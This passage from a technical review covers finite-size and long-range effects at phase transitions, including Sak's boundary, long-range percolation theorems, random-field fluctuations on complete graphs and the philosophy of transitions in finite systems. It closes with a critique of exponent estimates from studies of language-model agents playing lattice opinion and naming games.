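### Slow corrections

Near Sak's boundary, finite systems approach their limiting behaviour very slowly. Just above it, long-range coupling is irrelevant, but its effect fades only as L^(−D), where L is the lattice's linear size and D is the distance of σ from the boundary. At σ = 1.875 in the Ising model, D is 0.125, so doubling L removes only 8 per cent of the effect. At the boundary, the effect fades logarithmically, which Brezin and colleagues warn is easy to mistake for a power law with a small exponent.

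In their simplest formula for the susceptibility near the boundary, the apparent η exceeds the true one by D/(L^D − 1), or by 1/ln L when D = 0. The table compares this possible error with the measured excess over Sak's prediction, taking L as the width of the largest lattice in each study.

| Two-dimensional model | σ | Measured excess in η | Excess from slow corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ising | 1.75 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
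| Ising | 1.875 | 0.043 | 0.060 |
| Ising | 2 | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| Percolation | 43/24 ≈ 1.79 | 0.073 | 0.103 |
| Percolation | 1.875 | 0.040 | 0.067 |
| Percolation | 2 | 0.016 | 0.032 |

The comparison is rough because both studies removed some finite-size corrections before quoting η. Still, in every row the measured excess is smaller than the excess slow corrections alone could produce, and both shrink with σ in a similar way.

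The evidence from R_p has the same weakness. At σ = 1.875, Xiao and colleagues fitted corrections that shrink as L^(−0.5) or L^(−0.6), much faster than Sak's theory predicts. On their fitted curves, R_p goes from about −0.34 at L = 256 to between −0.21 and −0.22 at L = 8,192, shrinking in magnitude by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. If R_p were approaching zero as L^(−0.125), the factor would be 1.54. Two points are too few to establish that decay, but these data do not clearly exclude Sak's boundary.

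Xiao and colleagues also cite their simulations of magnets whose spins can point in any direction in a plane or in space. In two dimensions, such magnets order with long-range but not short-range coupling, and in the simulations the change occurred at σ = 2. This is little evidence about the Ising model, which orders in both cases. The simulations also showed order at exactly σ = 2, where an extension of the Mermin–Wagner theorem rules it out. In the usual estimate, the fluctuations that destroy the order there grow only as ln ln L, which rises by a fifth between L = 512 and L = 8,192, so lattices of this size can be misleading at the boundary.

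Theorists also disagree. Li and colleagues calculate that η departs from 2 − σ within the long-range regime, which would undermine Sak's argument, but their growth rate for long-range coupling at the short-range fixed point is a conjecture. Rong, like Behan and colleagues, defends η = 2 − σ as exact, for Sak's reason. *Critical aging and relaxation dynamics in long-range systems* (2026) keeps Sak's boundary and reports that others have attributed the Ising results that contradict it to logarithmic corrections. *The 6-ε Expansion for Long-Range Lee–Yang and Percolation Criticality* (2026), however, cites the recent simulations as evidence for a boundary at σ = 2. Sak's boundary seems the safer assumption for the Ising model, and the choice matters only in a narrow range of σ.

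### What mathematicians have proved

The most firmly established results are for long-range percolation, in which a link joins two sites at distance r with probability 1 − exp(−b/r^(d+σ)), independently of all other links. An infinite cluster appears when b exceeds a threshold. The upper critical dimension of percolation is six instead of four, so its mean-field regime ends at σ = d/3.

Hutchcroft surveys a proof that η = 2 − σ exactly whenever σ is below 1. In two dimensions the mean-field regime ends at σ = 2/3, so the theorem also covers part of the regime where other exponents vary. In simulations at σ = 0.9, where the theorem gives η = 1.1, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured 1.1000 ± 0.0001 in *Two-dimensional percolation with algebraically decaying interactions II*. They also found that 1/ν stays between 0.67 and 0.75 as σ rises from 2/3 to 2, while η falls from about 1.32 to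 0.22, so an experimenter who measured only ν could easily miss the change in universality class.

For σ between 1 and 2 in two dimensions, the theorem depends on a condition about the clusters that remain when b is at its threshold and every link longer than R is deleted. Two typical sites in the same remaining cluster must be at most some fixed multiple of R apart. Long links are then needed to connect distant sites. Hutchcroft's *Critical long-range percolation II* (2025) proves that η = 2 − σ wherever this condition holds. Below the upper critical dimension, the condition also implies that, at the threshold, the probability that a site's cluster has at least n members falls as n^(−(d−σ)/(d+σ)), compared with n^(−1/2) in mean-field theory.

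In their 2026 simulations, Liu and colleagues measured η = 0.353 at σ = 5/3, where the formula gives 0.333. If the measurement is right, the theorem implies that its condition fails there and that distant sites can connect without very long links. The system would then be neither long-range in Hutchcroft's sense nor in the short-range class, a possibility that no proof has yet ruled out.

### Disorder in the mean-field regime

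With ν = 1/σ, the Harris criterion for weak random-strength disorder, dν > 2, becomes

d/σ > 2, or σ < d/2,

which is exactly the mean-field regime. The agreement is not a coincidence. The variance of the disorder, measured against the distance from the transition, has a growth rate of 2/ν − d, which is 2σ − d when ν = 1/σ. The interactions between fluctuations grow at the same rate, so both become relevant at the same value of σ.

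Well inside the regime, the effect of the disorder fades quickly as the system nears the transition. In two dimensions with σ = 1/2, ν is 2 and the ratio Δ/t shrinks in proportion to t. When the distance from the transition goes from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the ratio falls by a factor of 100. In the three-dimensional Heisenberg magnet, it falls by only a fifth over the same range.

Just outside the regime, weak disorder changes the exponents of the Ising model. To first order, the model's ν there satisfies 1/ν = σ − (2σ − d)/3, so the disorder grows at the rate (2σ − d)/3, which is positive. This agrees with the separate universality class that Shapoval and Dudka found for diluted magnets with interactions of intermediate range.

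Random fields, by contrast, are relevant even where mean-field exponents hold. But the earlier condition for order to survive weak random fields in one and two dimensions, that the coupling falls more slowly than r^(−3d/2), is equivalent to σ < d/2, which is the same boundary.

### When energies no longer add up

If σ is zero or negative, a unit's total coupling grows with the size of the system. At σ = −d, the coupling does not depend on distance, and the lattice is effectively a complete graph. Each unit's total coupling is then proportional to N, so the transition temperature is too, and a large enough population orders at any given noise level.

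The fully connected model divides the coupling by N, giving K/N, so that its threshold does not depend on size. Whether this suits a group of agents depends on whether they respond to the share of others who hold an opinion or to their number. Xiao and colleagues use a similar rule at every σ, scaling the couplings so that each spin's couplings sum to 4, as they do with four nearest neighbours. The critical temperature of their Ising model then ranges from 2.27 with nearest-neighbour coupling to 4 on the complete graph.

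After this division the energy is proportional to N but still not *additive*, meaning that the energy of the whole is not the sum of the energies of its parts. In a complete graph with coupling J/N, where half the units are up and half are down, each half on its own has energy −JN/8. These energies add up to −JN/4, but the energy of the whole is zero. In a short-range magnet the discrepancy would come only from the wall between the halves, which is a negligible share of a large system.

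Non-additive systems can behave differently depending on what is held fixed, such as temperature or energy. Physicists call the set of states compatible with such a condition an *ensemble*. In large short-range systems, different ensembles usually give the same results, because a system whose average is fixed at an unfavourable value can split into two regions that are each in a favourable state. A system on a complete graph can't split this way, because every unit interacts with every other and there are no separate regions.

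The fully connected model shows this disagreement if we fix the majority m instead of the bias h. Rearranging its equation gives the required bias, h = artanh m − Km. At K = 1.5, holding m at 0.3 requires a bias of 0.14 against the majority. This state is unstable if we fix the bias and let m change. A short-range magnet held at the same average would form an up region and a down region and need no opposing field.

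Non-additive systems can also stay out of equilibrium for a time that grows with N. Suppose K = 1.5 and a bias of 0.1 favours one opinion, but 90 per cent of the population holds the other. To escape, that majority has to shrink to about 60 per cent across the whole population, which is a less likely state. In the fully connected model, the waiting time is proportional to about exp(0.042N), so every additional 100 units multiplies it by 67. In a short-range magnet, a favoured region can start small and spread, so the waiting time does not grow with the size of the system.

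Particles that move under long-range forces show a related effect, which Campa, Dauxois and Ruffo reviewed in 2009. Each particle responds almost entirely to the average force from all the others. The small deviations from this average that would bring the system to equilibrium weaken as the number of particles, N, grows, so larger systems can remain in a *quasi-stationary* state for longer.

### One class or a family

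When every unit interacts with every other, correlations cannot depend on distance. If the units are also identical and have two equivalent states, the continuous transition belongs to a single class with mean-field exponents. At intermediate range, each value of σ has its own class, so knowing only that a population has long-range influence is not enough to predict its exponents.

Liu and colleagues' 2026 simulations of the mean-field regime on a two-dimensional lattice included σ = 1/5, 1/3 and 1/2. At all three values, quantities measured over the whole system, such as the size of the largest cluster, followed the exponents of the complete graph. Spatial patterns still depended on σ, with η close to 1.80, 1.67 and 1.50 respectively. An experimenter who records only the average opinion of a population could therefore treat the population as fully connected for any σ in this regime. To predict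 how opinions cluster in space, or to predict anything in the middle regime, the experimenter would first have to measure how influence falls with distance.

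## What does a small population do to a transition?

In equilibrium, a finite population never has a perfectly sharp transition, because its partition function Z, the sum over configurations that determines all its properties, has only finitely many smooth terms. *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) explains how infinite size removes this obstacle, using a theory that Yang and Lee began in 1952. Z can be zero if the bias h is allowed to take complex values. For a single unit, Z = e^h + e^(−h), which is positive for every real h but zero at h = iπ/2. A transition at a real value of h requires zeros arbitrarily close to that value, and in a finite population all the zeros are some distance from the real values.

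In the fully connected model, we can see the zeros close in. Above K = 1 and near h = 0, almost all of Z comes from the two majorities, +m* and −m*, which contribute e^(Nm*h) and e^(−Nm*h). The nearest zero is therefore π/(2Nm*) away from h = 0, and the average opinion is

m = m* tanh(Nm*h).

The switch from one majority to the other spreads over values of h within about 1/(Nm*) of zero. At K = 1.2, where m* = 0.66, this distance is 0.015 for 100 units and 0.0015 for 1,000.

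### Rounding and shift on a lattice

Finite size affects a lattice once the correlation length ξ reaches the lattice's width L. Since ξ ∝ |t|^(−ν), this happens at a distance from the transition of

|t| ∝ L^(−1/ν).

Closer to T_c than this, the fluctuations cannot spread any further. The susceptibility measures the response to a small field. It would be infinite at T_c in an infinite system, but in a finite one it has only a rounded peak. The peak's height grows as L^(γ/ν), where γ is the susceptibility exponent, and its width and displacement from T_c shrink as L^(−1/ν). At T_c, the typical size of m is proportional to L^(−β/ν) instead of zero.

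This remaining order can be large. In the two-dimensional Ising model, β/ν is 1/8. If the constant of proportionality is one, m at T_c is about 0.75 on a lattice 10 sites wide and still about 0.42 on one 1,000 sites wide. A clear majority among agents on a square lattice therefore does not prove that their coupling exceeds the threshold.

Simulators deal with this by comparing populations of different sizes. In *Opinion dynamics on social proximity disordered networks* (2026), consensus falls as a nonconformity parameter rises. The fall is steeper in larger populations, and less consensus remains beyond the transition. The threshold for an infinite population comes from the Binder cumulant, U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where the brackets denote averages over time or repeated runs. In a large population, U is near 0 without order and near 2/3 with a firm majority. At the threshold, its value hardly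 depends on population size, so the curves of U for different sizes cross there.

These powers of L apply only below the upper critical dimension. Vojta notes that above it, the shift generally follows an exponent other than 1/ν. *Boundary conditions and universal finite-size scaling* (2023) proves, for a simplified hierarchical model, that fluctuations at the transition above this dimension depend on the fourth root of the number of sites. Fluctuations at the transition on a complete graph depend on the same root.

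### The window on a complete graph

For identical units without bias, the probability of each m depends on two things. Agreement multiplies it by exp(NKm²/2), but there are fewer ways to arrange a larger majority, which divides it by about exp{N(m²/2 + m⁴/12)}. Near the threshold, then,

P(m) ∝ exp{N[(K − 1)m²/2 − m⁴/12]}.

At K = 1 the quadratic term vanishes and only the quartic term limits m. Nm⁴/12 is typically of order one, so m is of order N^(−1/4). The root-mean-square value of m is 1.08 N^(−1/4), or 0.61 for ten units. Summing over all configurations of ten units gives 0.59, so the formula works even for a very small group. For ten independent units, the root-mean-square value would be 0.32.

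The quadratic term matters only if N(K − 1)m² is at least of order one. With m ~ N^(−1/4), this requires K to differ from 1 by more than about N^(−1/2), so the rounded region is about that wide. *Distribution of the magnetization of the critical Ising model* (2026) gives the exact limit. If K = 1 + θ/√N, the rescaled order y = N^(1/4)m has a density proportional to exp(θy²/2 − y⁴/12), and the variance of |m| is greatest at θ ≈ 1.24. An experimenter who takes the peak in the fluctuations as the threshold would therefore put it at about K = 1.12 in a group of 100 and 1.04 in a group of 1,000, although the true value is 1.

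### Fixed preferences widen the window

Now give each unit a small permanent preference h_i, drawn independently from a symmetric distribution of spread σ. The preferences average to zero in an infinite population, but in a group of N their average is typically

h̄ ≈ σ/√N.

The group responds to this chance imbalance as it would to a common bias h̄, which is proportional to N^(−1/2). At the threshold, K = 1, the cubic equation m³/3 = (K − 1)m + h̄ gives m = (3h̄)^(1/3), which is proportional to N^(−1/6). The imbalance stops mattering when (K − 1)m exceeds h̄, or equivalently when K − 1 exceeds h̄/m. The width of the rounded region is therefore proportional to N^(−1/2)/N^(−1/6) = N^(−1/3).

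The table sets all constants to one. For the order parameter with fixed preferences, this corresponds to σ = 1/3.

| N | Identical units: width in K, N^(−1/2) | Identical units: order at threshold, N^(−1/4) | Fixed preferences: width in K, N^(−1/3) | Fixed preferences: order at threshold, N^(−1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
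| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A million units with fixed preferences have as much order at the threshold as 10,000 identical units. The preferences also raise the threshold slightly and change the constants, but they don't change the exponents if their distribution gives a continuous transition.

*Fluctuations in the Curie-Weiss Version of the Random Field Ising Model* (Amaro de Matos and Perez, 1991) derives the same powers rigorously. If the first non-constant term in the expansion of the free energy around its minimum has power 2k, the fluctuations of m shrink as N^(−1/[2(2k−1)]). At an ordinary continuous transition k is 2, which gives N^(−1/6). Without random fields, Ellis and Newman had found N^(−1/(2k)), which is N^(−1/4) when k is 2. At a tricritical point k is 3 and the fluctuations with random fields shrink only as N^(−1/10), so a million units would still have m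 of about 0.25. This pattern follows from the cubic equation, which becomes m^(2k−1) ∝ h̄ at a minimum of type k.

The strong correlations at the transition amplify the imbalance in the fields until it outweighs the thermal noise. The 1991 paper corrects a 1988 letter, *Fluctuations in the Curie-Weiss Version of the Ising Model with Random Field*, in which Amaro de Matos and Perez had announced that the power was still 1/4 and that the result was the same for every sample. They had reasoned that the correlations would suppress the effect of the fields.

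Preferences matter this much only when the group is large enough. The noise gives m ≈ 1.08 N^(−1/4), and a typical imbalance in preferences gives m ≈ (3σ)^(1/3) N^(−1/6). The two are equal at N ≈ 0.03/σ⁴, which is about 4 units for σ = 0.3, about 300 for σ = 0.1 and about 40,000 for σ = 0.03. Small differences in preference can therefore go unnoticed in a pilot experiment but outweigh the noise in a larger one.

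### Two groups from the same distribution

Here too, the order parameter m is not self-averaging at the threshold. Suppose an experimenter draws two groups of 1,000 from a population with σ = 1/3 and holds both at the threshold. If the average preference is one standard deviation above zero in one group and one below in the other, the cubic equation gives m ≈ +0.32 and m ≈ −0.32. In a third group whose preferences happened to cancel, m would fluctuate around zero by about 0.19.

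Above the threshold, the imbalance determines which majority a group favours. The probabilities of the two majorities differ by a factor of exp(2Nh̄m*), and the typical size of Nh̄ grows as σ√N. At K = 1.2 with σ = 0.1, a typical group of 1,000 favours one side by about 60 to 1, and another group drawn in the same way may favour the other side just as strongly. This disagreement between groups doesn't fade as they get larger. Amaro de Matos, Patrick and Zagrebnov find in *Random Infinite-Volume Gibbs States for the Curie-Weiss Random Field Ising Model* that even the limiting state of an infinite population is random.

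Networks can differ in a similar way even when their units have no preferences. If every unit in a random network has the same number of links, m at the threshold follows the complete-graph distribution with a different constant, according to *Distribution of the magnetization of the critical Ising model*. If the links are placed independently, so that some units have more than others, m follows a mixture of the distributions for different values of θ, as though each network had its own threshold.

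Fixed preferences also speed up the fluctuations at the threshold. Collet and Dai Pra (2011), in *The role of disorder in the dynamics of critical fluctuations*, show that the fluctuations evolve over a time of order N^(1/4) with random fields and N^(1/2) without them. A steady push of σ/√N takes about N^(1/4) rounds of updates to move m by N^(−1/4), while undirected noise takes about √N rounds. For 10,000 units, that is roughly 10 rounds compared with 100. In the Kuramoto model, whose units are rotators rather than two-state spins, the time remains of order N^(1/2) even with disorder. The two models therefore share a universality class in this respect only when the units within each model are identical.

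### How long a consensus lasts

Without bias, chance eventually reverses any majority in a finite population. The population must pass through an even split first, and the wait depends on how improbable that split is. Near a split of m, the pull towards greater agreement is Km − artanh m per unit, and integrating this from 0 to m* gives the height of the barrier per unit. At K = 1.2 the height is 0.024, so the waiting time contains a factor of e^0.24 ≈ 1.3 for 10 units, e^2.4 ≈ 11 for 100 and e^24 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰ for 1,000.

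Ding, Lubetzky and Peres (2008), in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, supply the time step that this factor multiplies. They prove that the population forgets its starting state after a number of single-unit updates of order

(N/δ) exp(N × barrier), where δ = K − 1.

One basic step therefore takes N/δ updates, or five per unit at K = 1.2. Up to a constant factor, a group of 100 reverses after about 55 updates per unit. If each unit updates once per second, a group of 1,000 would take thousands of years to reverse.

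Just above the threshold, the barrier is approximately (3/4)δ² per unit, so a consensus becomes durable when Nδ² is well above one. This means that K exceeds 1 by more than about N^(−1/2), which is again the width of the rounded region. Inside that region, Ding and colleagues find a time of order N^(3/2) updates, or √N updates per unit.

A population settles into a majority far faster than it reverses one. In *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007), Levin, Luczak and Peres prove that if the population cannot cross to the other side, it reaches its usual state after about N ln N updates. An experiment of fixed length can therefore misrepresent both small and large groups. In a long run, ten units switch sides so often that their average m is near zero, although a majority exists most of the time. Recording |m| avoids this mistake. A thousand units stay with whichever opinion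 won first, so they appear to have a built-in preference for it. Starting runs from both majorities exposes this error.

### Exponents that depend on the sizes studied

A straight line on a log-log plot is the usual evidence for a critical exponent. If the data cover only a limited range of sizes, the line's slope gives an *effective exponent*, which may match the wrong universality class or none.

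In the fully connected model with σ = 0.1, for example, the root-mean-square m at the threshold, averaged over both the noise and the draw of preferences, falls from about 0.6 at N = 10 to 0.21 at N = 1,000. A fit to these two values gives a power of 0.23, which an experimenter could easily mistake for the 1/4 expected of identical units. Between 100 and 10,000 units the power is about 0.215, and it approaches its true value of 1/6 only in much larger groups.

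A similar problem held up research on the diluted Ising magnet for years. According to *Weak quenched disorder and criticality*, the first simulations gave the exponents of the pure magnet over a wide range of dilution, but later ones seemed to show exponents that varied continuously with the share of empty sites. Ballesteros, Fernández and colleagues (1998), in *Critical exponents of the three dimensional diluted Ising model*, resolved the contradiction by comparing lattices of width L with lattices of width 2L, usually in 20,000 samples for each size and dilution.

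| Widths compared | Apparent ν, 10% of sites empty | 20% empty | 35% empty | 50% empty | 60% empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 16 | 0.666 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.745 | 0.772 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.664 | 0.685 | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.753 |
| 32 and 64 | 0.663 | 0.684 | 0.705 | 0.719 | 0.738 |
| 64 and 128 | 0.664 | 0.686 | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.718 |

Within any one row, ν appears to depend on dilution. But the values in the strong-dilution columns fall steadily down the table, and Ballesteros and colleagues found a single value for the four columns from 20 to 60 per cent only after extrapolating to infinite size. The extrapolation matters because the leading correction shrinks roughly as L^(−0.37), so doubling the width removes less than a quarter of it.

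The values in the 10 per cent column hardly change, yet Ballesteros and colleagues regard them as temporary too. Stability over a factor of 16 in width is therefore not enough to show that an exponent has converged, and neither is agreement between different quantities. An apparent ν of 2/3 implies α = 2 − 3ν = 0, which means the specific heat should grow logarithmically. At this dilution it did, so the temporary exponents satisfied the same relation as true ones. *Bond dilution in the 3D Ising model* reports the same influence of the pure magnet when a small share of the bonds is missing.

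A better test is to refit the exponent as the smallest sizes are dropped one at a time, then to repeat the fit at different strengths of disorder. If the exponent changes in either case, it is probably not yet the exponent of a universality class.

### Do finite systems have phase transitions?

Water boils in a kettle that contains finitely many molecules. In *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously* (2001), Callender sets out the resulting puzzle as four propositions that cannot all be true:

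1. Real systems have finitely many parts.
2. Real systems undergo phase transitions.
3. A phase transition occurs when the partition function has a singularity.
4. Statistical mechanics describes phase transitions.

Some writers keep the first three and conclude that phase transitions are emergent in a sense that mechanics cannot explain. Callender instead rejects the third. Thermodynamics represents boiling as a singularity, but he sees no reason for a theory of finitely many molecules to do the same. The partition function of the water in a real kettle is smooth and only resembles a singular one.

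Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, replies that the difference between two phases is a real physical discontinuity, and that only a mathematical discontinuity can represent it. He denies that a steep curve approximates a kink in any relevant sense: "Smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear." The order of the limits also matters at a critical point, because a transition appears only if N is taken to infinity before the temperature approaches T_c. He compares this to a dripping tap. The neck of water has the same shape just before it breaks, however the drop formed, and physicists explain this with equations that treat water as continuous and become singular at the break.

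Butterfield accepts that the strict discontinuity can be deduced only in the infinite limit, but argues that a weaker version already appears in finite systems and is the physically real one. His example is a magnet below T_c, whose response to a changing field becomes steeper as N grows, as in m = m* tanh(Nm*h). Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, similarly describe transitions in large finite systems as "incipient singularities".

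The fully connected model supports Callender and Butterfield on approximation. At K = 1, where Batterman says approximation fails, the scaling formula gives m = 0.61 for ten units and the exact sum gives 0.59. But the formula comes from letting N grow while (K − 1)√N stays fixed. No single group has an exponent of 1/4, because an exponent describes how a sequence of ever larger groups behaves, so the limit is still needed to explain why different systems share an exponent.

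Butterfield endorses Mainwood's proposal (*Phase Transitions in Finite Systems*, 2005) that a finite system has a phase transition if the free energy of its infinite counterpart has a singularity, perhaps with the added condition that the system's size, N, is large enough. Under this definition, water boiling in a kettle counts as a phase transition. The definition excludes changes that occur only in finite populations, although these can matter a great deal in practice. *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation*, by Toral and Tessone, reviews apparent transitions that disappear as N goes to infinity in two well-known models, Galam's of opinion spreading and Axelrod's of culture. Toral and Tessone argue that the infinite limit can miss the essential behaviour of social systems, which have far fewer members than a kettle of water has molecules.

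Mainwood's criterion also assumes that a finite system has only one infinite counterpart, but a group with fixed differences has more than one. If a team of ten agents with ten different roles grows by adding agents with new roles drawn from the same distribution, its average preference shrinks as 1/√N and the transition sharpens. If it grows by adding copies of the original ten, its average preference stays at about 0.3σ, and this bias keeps the change gradual.

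## Do groups of identical language-model agents show the exponents of a known class?

Two studies have estimated scaling exponents for groups of identical agents, but neither located a critical point at which an exponent could identify a universality class. De Nobili's lattice study can be compared with the two-dimensional Ising model. In a later study by De Nobili and colleagues, the task is for fully connected agents to agree on a name. Both studies used small open models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters.

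### Yes and no on a lattice

Each agent on De Nobili's square lattice holds the state "yes" or "no". A program repeatedly picks an agent at random, lists the states of its four neighbours, and asks which state it would like to have. The answer becomes the agent's new state. The agents have no memory, and the prompt leaves out the agent's own current state. For each model, De Nobili varied only the temperature setting and the lattice size. The study took about a billion queries, and the exponents were estimated from lattices only 10 to 30 agents wide.

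To estimate an exponent, De Nobili measured how much the size of the majority fluctuates,

χ = (N/T)(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨|m|⟩²),

where T is the temperature setting. At a genuine critical point the peak in χ grows as L^(γ/ν), and γ/ν is 7/4 in the two-dimensional Ising class. If the agents ignored one another, γ/ν would be 0, because the variance of their average falls as 1/N and cancels the factor N. It would be 2 if the variance did not fall with size at all.

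De Nobili also recorded every update, in order to separate conformity from bias. Let k be the number of neighbours holding "yes" minus the number holding "no". The fit is

½ ln[P(yes)/P(no)] = h + Jk,

where the slope J is the coupling to one neighbour and h is the agent's preference when its neighbours are evenly split.

| Model | Lattice widths | γ/ν (Ising: 1.75) | Coupling J | Bias h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
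| llama3.1:8b | 10 to 24 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | About 0.35 at the lowest T | About 2.8 at the lowest T |
| phi4-mini:3.8b | 10 to 24 | 1.75 ± 0.13 | Near 0 throughout | Falls from 2.7 to near 0 by T ≈ 0.3 |
| mistral:7b | 10 to 30 | 2.01 ± 0.04 | 0.1 to 0.2, uncertain | 1.3 at T = 0.4, then a slow decline |

The bias can outweigh the combined influence of all an agent's neighbours. If all four neighbours of a llama agent hold "no" at the lowest temperature, h + Jk is 2.8 − 1.4 = 1.4, and the agent still answers "yes" 94 per cent of the time. De Nobili concludes that the agents mostly agree because they share a preference.

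### Why the bias removes the transition

The Ising transition on this lattice requires zero bias and a coupling of 0.44. None of the three models reached that coupling, and their biases were large wherever the lattice was well ordered.

Even a tiny bias would matter, because its effect grows with scale as L^(15/8). If all constants are one, any bias above about L^(−15/8) noticeably affects a lattice at the critical coupling. This threshold is 0.013 for a lattice 10 agents wide and 0.003 for one 24 wide. The biases in the table are up to a thousand times larger. A lattice with such a bias never has two equivalent majorities. As T rises, the bias weakens and m falls smoothly, which is a crossover rather than a phase transition.

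### One match and one suspicious value

De Nobili says in the abstract that all three exponents are incompatible with the Ising class, but later accepts that phi4-mini's 1.75 ± 0.13 is compatible and judges the match a coincidence. Because J is near zero, the agents cannot develop the long-range correlations that produce 7/4 in a magnet. De Nobili attributes phi4-mini's value to a steep crossover, in which the bias almost disappears as T rises by about 0.2.

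The argument against Ising behaviour is convincing if the fitted J is right, but a steep crossover does not explain the exponent of 1.75. For independent agents, χ is close to (1 − m²)/T, which does not depend on L however quickly the bias changes. With an exponent of 1.75, the peak grew by a factor of 4.6 between L = 10 and L = 24. Either the agents influence one another in a way that a linear fit in k does not capture, or some runs had not settled.

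Mistral's exponent of 2 may come from how De Nobili combined the runs. In half of them, the program swapped the words "yes" and "no", both in the prompts and when it read the answers, so that the bias would cancel on average. For mistral at T = 1.2, m settled near 1 in the normal runs and near −0.5 in the swapped ones. Pooling them gives |m| a variance of 0.0625, even if m never fluctuates within a run. This variance alone adds 0.052N to χ, and that contribution grows exactly as L². At L = 35 it is 64, while the measured peak was about 80. De Nobili attributes the exponent to small independent fluctuations around a strong majority, but those would give an exponent of 0.

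If the swap covers both the prompts and the answers, the model reads and writes the same words in both sets of runs, and only the sign in the experimenter's records changes. The two sets should then be mirror images however strong the bias is, so the symmetry that De Nobili found for llama and phi4-mini is no evidence that the bias is gone. The lack of symmetry for mistral suggests that the runs had not settled or that the swap changed the prompt in some other way.

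Lattices of odd width gave different exponents from those of even width, most noticeably for llama, and De Nobili used only the even ones. Nothing in an Ising magnet whose neighbours favour agreement would cause this difference.

### The naming game and its two rates

In the naming game, each agent keeps a list of words for the same thing. At each step, a random speaker sends a word from its list to a random listener. If the listener already has the word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. In a fully connected group of N agents, the number of interactions before everyone has the same single word grows as N^(3/2).

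De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, replaced the listener's check of its word list with a query to a language model. If the model answers "yes", both agents keep only the new word. If it answers "no", the listener adds the word unless it is already there. The listener's acceptance rate, the probability of a "yes", is π when the word is on its list and φ when it is not. The classical game has π = 1 and φ = 0.

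A short calculation shows when these rates lead to agreement. Suppose only the words A and B remain. A share x of the agents has only A, a share y has only B, and a share z has both. When an agent with only A meets an agent with both, A's lead over B can change in several ways:

- The A-only agent speaks. With probability π the other agent drops B, and A's lead grows by one.
- The agent with both words speaks and says A, which happens half the time. With probability π it drops B itself, and the lead again grows by one.
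- The agent with both words says B. With probability φ both agents switch to B alone, and the lead shrinks by three. Otherwise the listener adds B, and the lead shrinks by one.

Adding these up gives π + π/2 − 3φ/2 − (1 − φ)/2 = ½(3π − 2φ − 1). Meetings between B-only agents and agents with both words give the same result with the opposite sign, and all other meetings cancel on average. The lead u = x − y therefore changes as

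du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u,

with time in rounds of N interactions. A small lead grows only if 3π − 2φ − 1 > 0. When φ = 0 the condition is π > 1/3, a threshold already known from an earlier version of the game. Mistaken acceptances raise it.

| Model | π as T rises from 0.05 to 2 | φ | 3π − 2φ − 1 | Exponent of consensus time (classical: 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.1:8b | 1.0 to 0.55 | Up to 0.5 early in a run at T = 2, then falling | Briefly negative at T = 2 | 1.61 ± 0.28 |
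| mistral:7b | About 1 | Below 0.15, soon 0 | About 2 | 1.28 ± 0.13 |
| phi3:14b | 0.75 to 0.30 | Near 0 | 1.25 to −0.1 | 1.59 ± 0.47 |

At T = 2, phi3 is just below the threshold, yet its groups still reached consensus. De Nobili and colleagues point out that the threshold is sharp only in an infinite group. In a group of 150 with two words left, the equation implies that a lead takes about 40 rounds to shrink substantially, while chance makes u fluctuate by about 0.3, so the group can easily reach consensus by luck.

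The evidence for phi3 is weaker at low temperature. Some groups had not agreed after 175,000 interactions, so the exponent for phi3 is only a lower bound. At T = 0.05, De Nobili and colleagues describe agents with more than 30 words each in a group with about seven distinct words. The agents' lists must therefore have contained repeats, which the rules do not allow.

The rates also depend on an odd prompt. The model receives the list and the question "Do we add w to the list?", but "yes" deletes the rest of the list and "no" adds the word. An agent that took the question literally would answer "no" for a word already on its list, giving π = 0. De Nobili and colleagues did not test other wordings.

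### What half a decade of sizes can show

The groups had 50, 70, 90, 110 or 150 agents, a threefold range. Over this range, N^1.5 grows by a factor of 5.2 and N^1.61 by a factor of 5.9, so telling the two exponents apart means detecting a 13 per cent difference with 10 to 15 runs per point.

A correction that becomes negligible in large groups can easily shift the exponent by more than that. Mistral agents play almost exactly the classical game, yet their measured exponent is 0.22 below the classical value of 1.5. If their consensus time were N^(3/2) + 7N, a fit between 50 and 150 agents would give the measured 1.28, and a fit between 5,000 and 15,000 agents would give 1.46.

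Llama's exponent rises from about 1.3 at low temperature to 2.0 at T = 2. An exponent of 2 is expected near the threshold, so the rise could occur without a change of class. When 3π − 2φ − 1 is zero, nothing drives the lead up or down. Each interaction shifts it by about 1/N at random, so it takes about N² interactions to reach 1. A group slightly above the threshold behaves the same way when N is small, and the steady growth of the lead takes over only when N is large. De Nobili and colleagues also conclude that they cannot distinguish a new class from a slow crossover of this sort with their data.

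Small system sizes also distort exponent estimates for real Ising models. *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice* (2026) reports γ/ν ≈ 2.04 and ν ≈ 0.57 from small three-dimensional lattices, while the accepted values are 1.96 and 0.63.

### Do different exponents rule out universality?

The disagreement between the three lattice exponents suggests that these lattices have no Ising critical point as T changes, although the fitted J and h show this more directly. De Nobili takes the disagreement as strong evidence against universal Ising behaviour, but universality only predicts that systems share exponents at their critical points. Three magnets that belong to the Ising class without a field could still produce three different effective exponents in strong fields that weakened at different rates as the magnets warmed. The lattice study therefore leaves open which class the agents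 would belong to without their bias.

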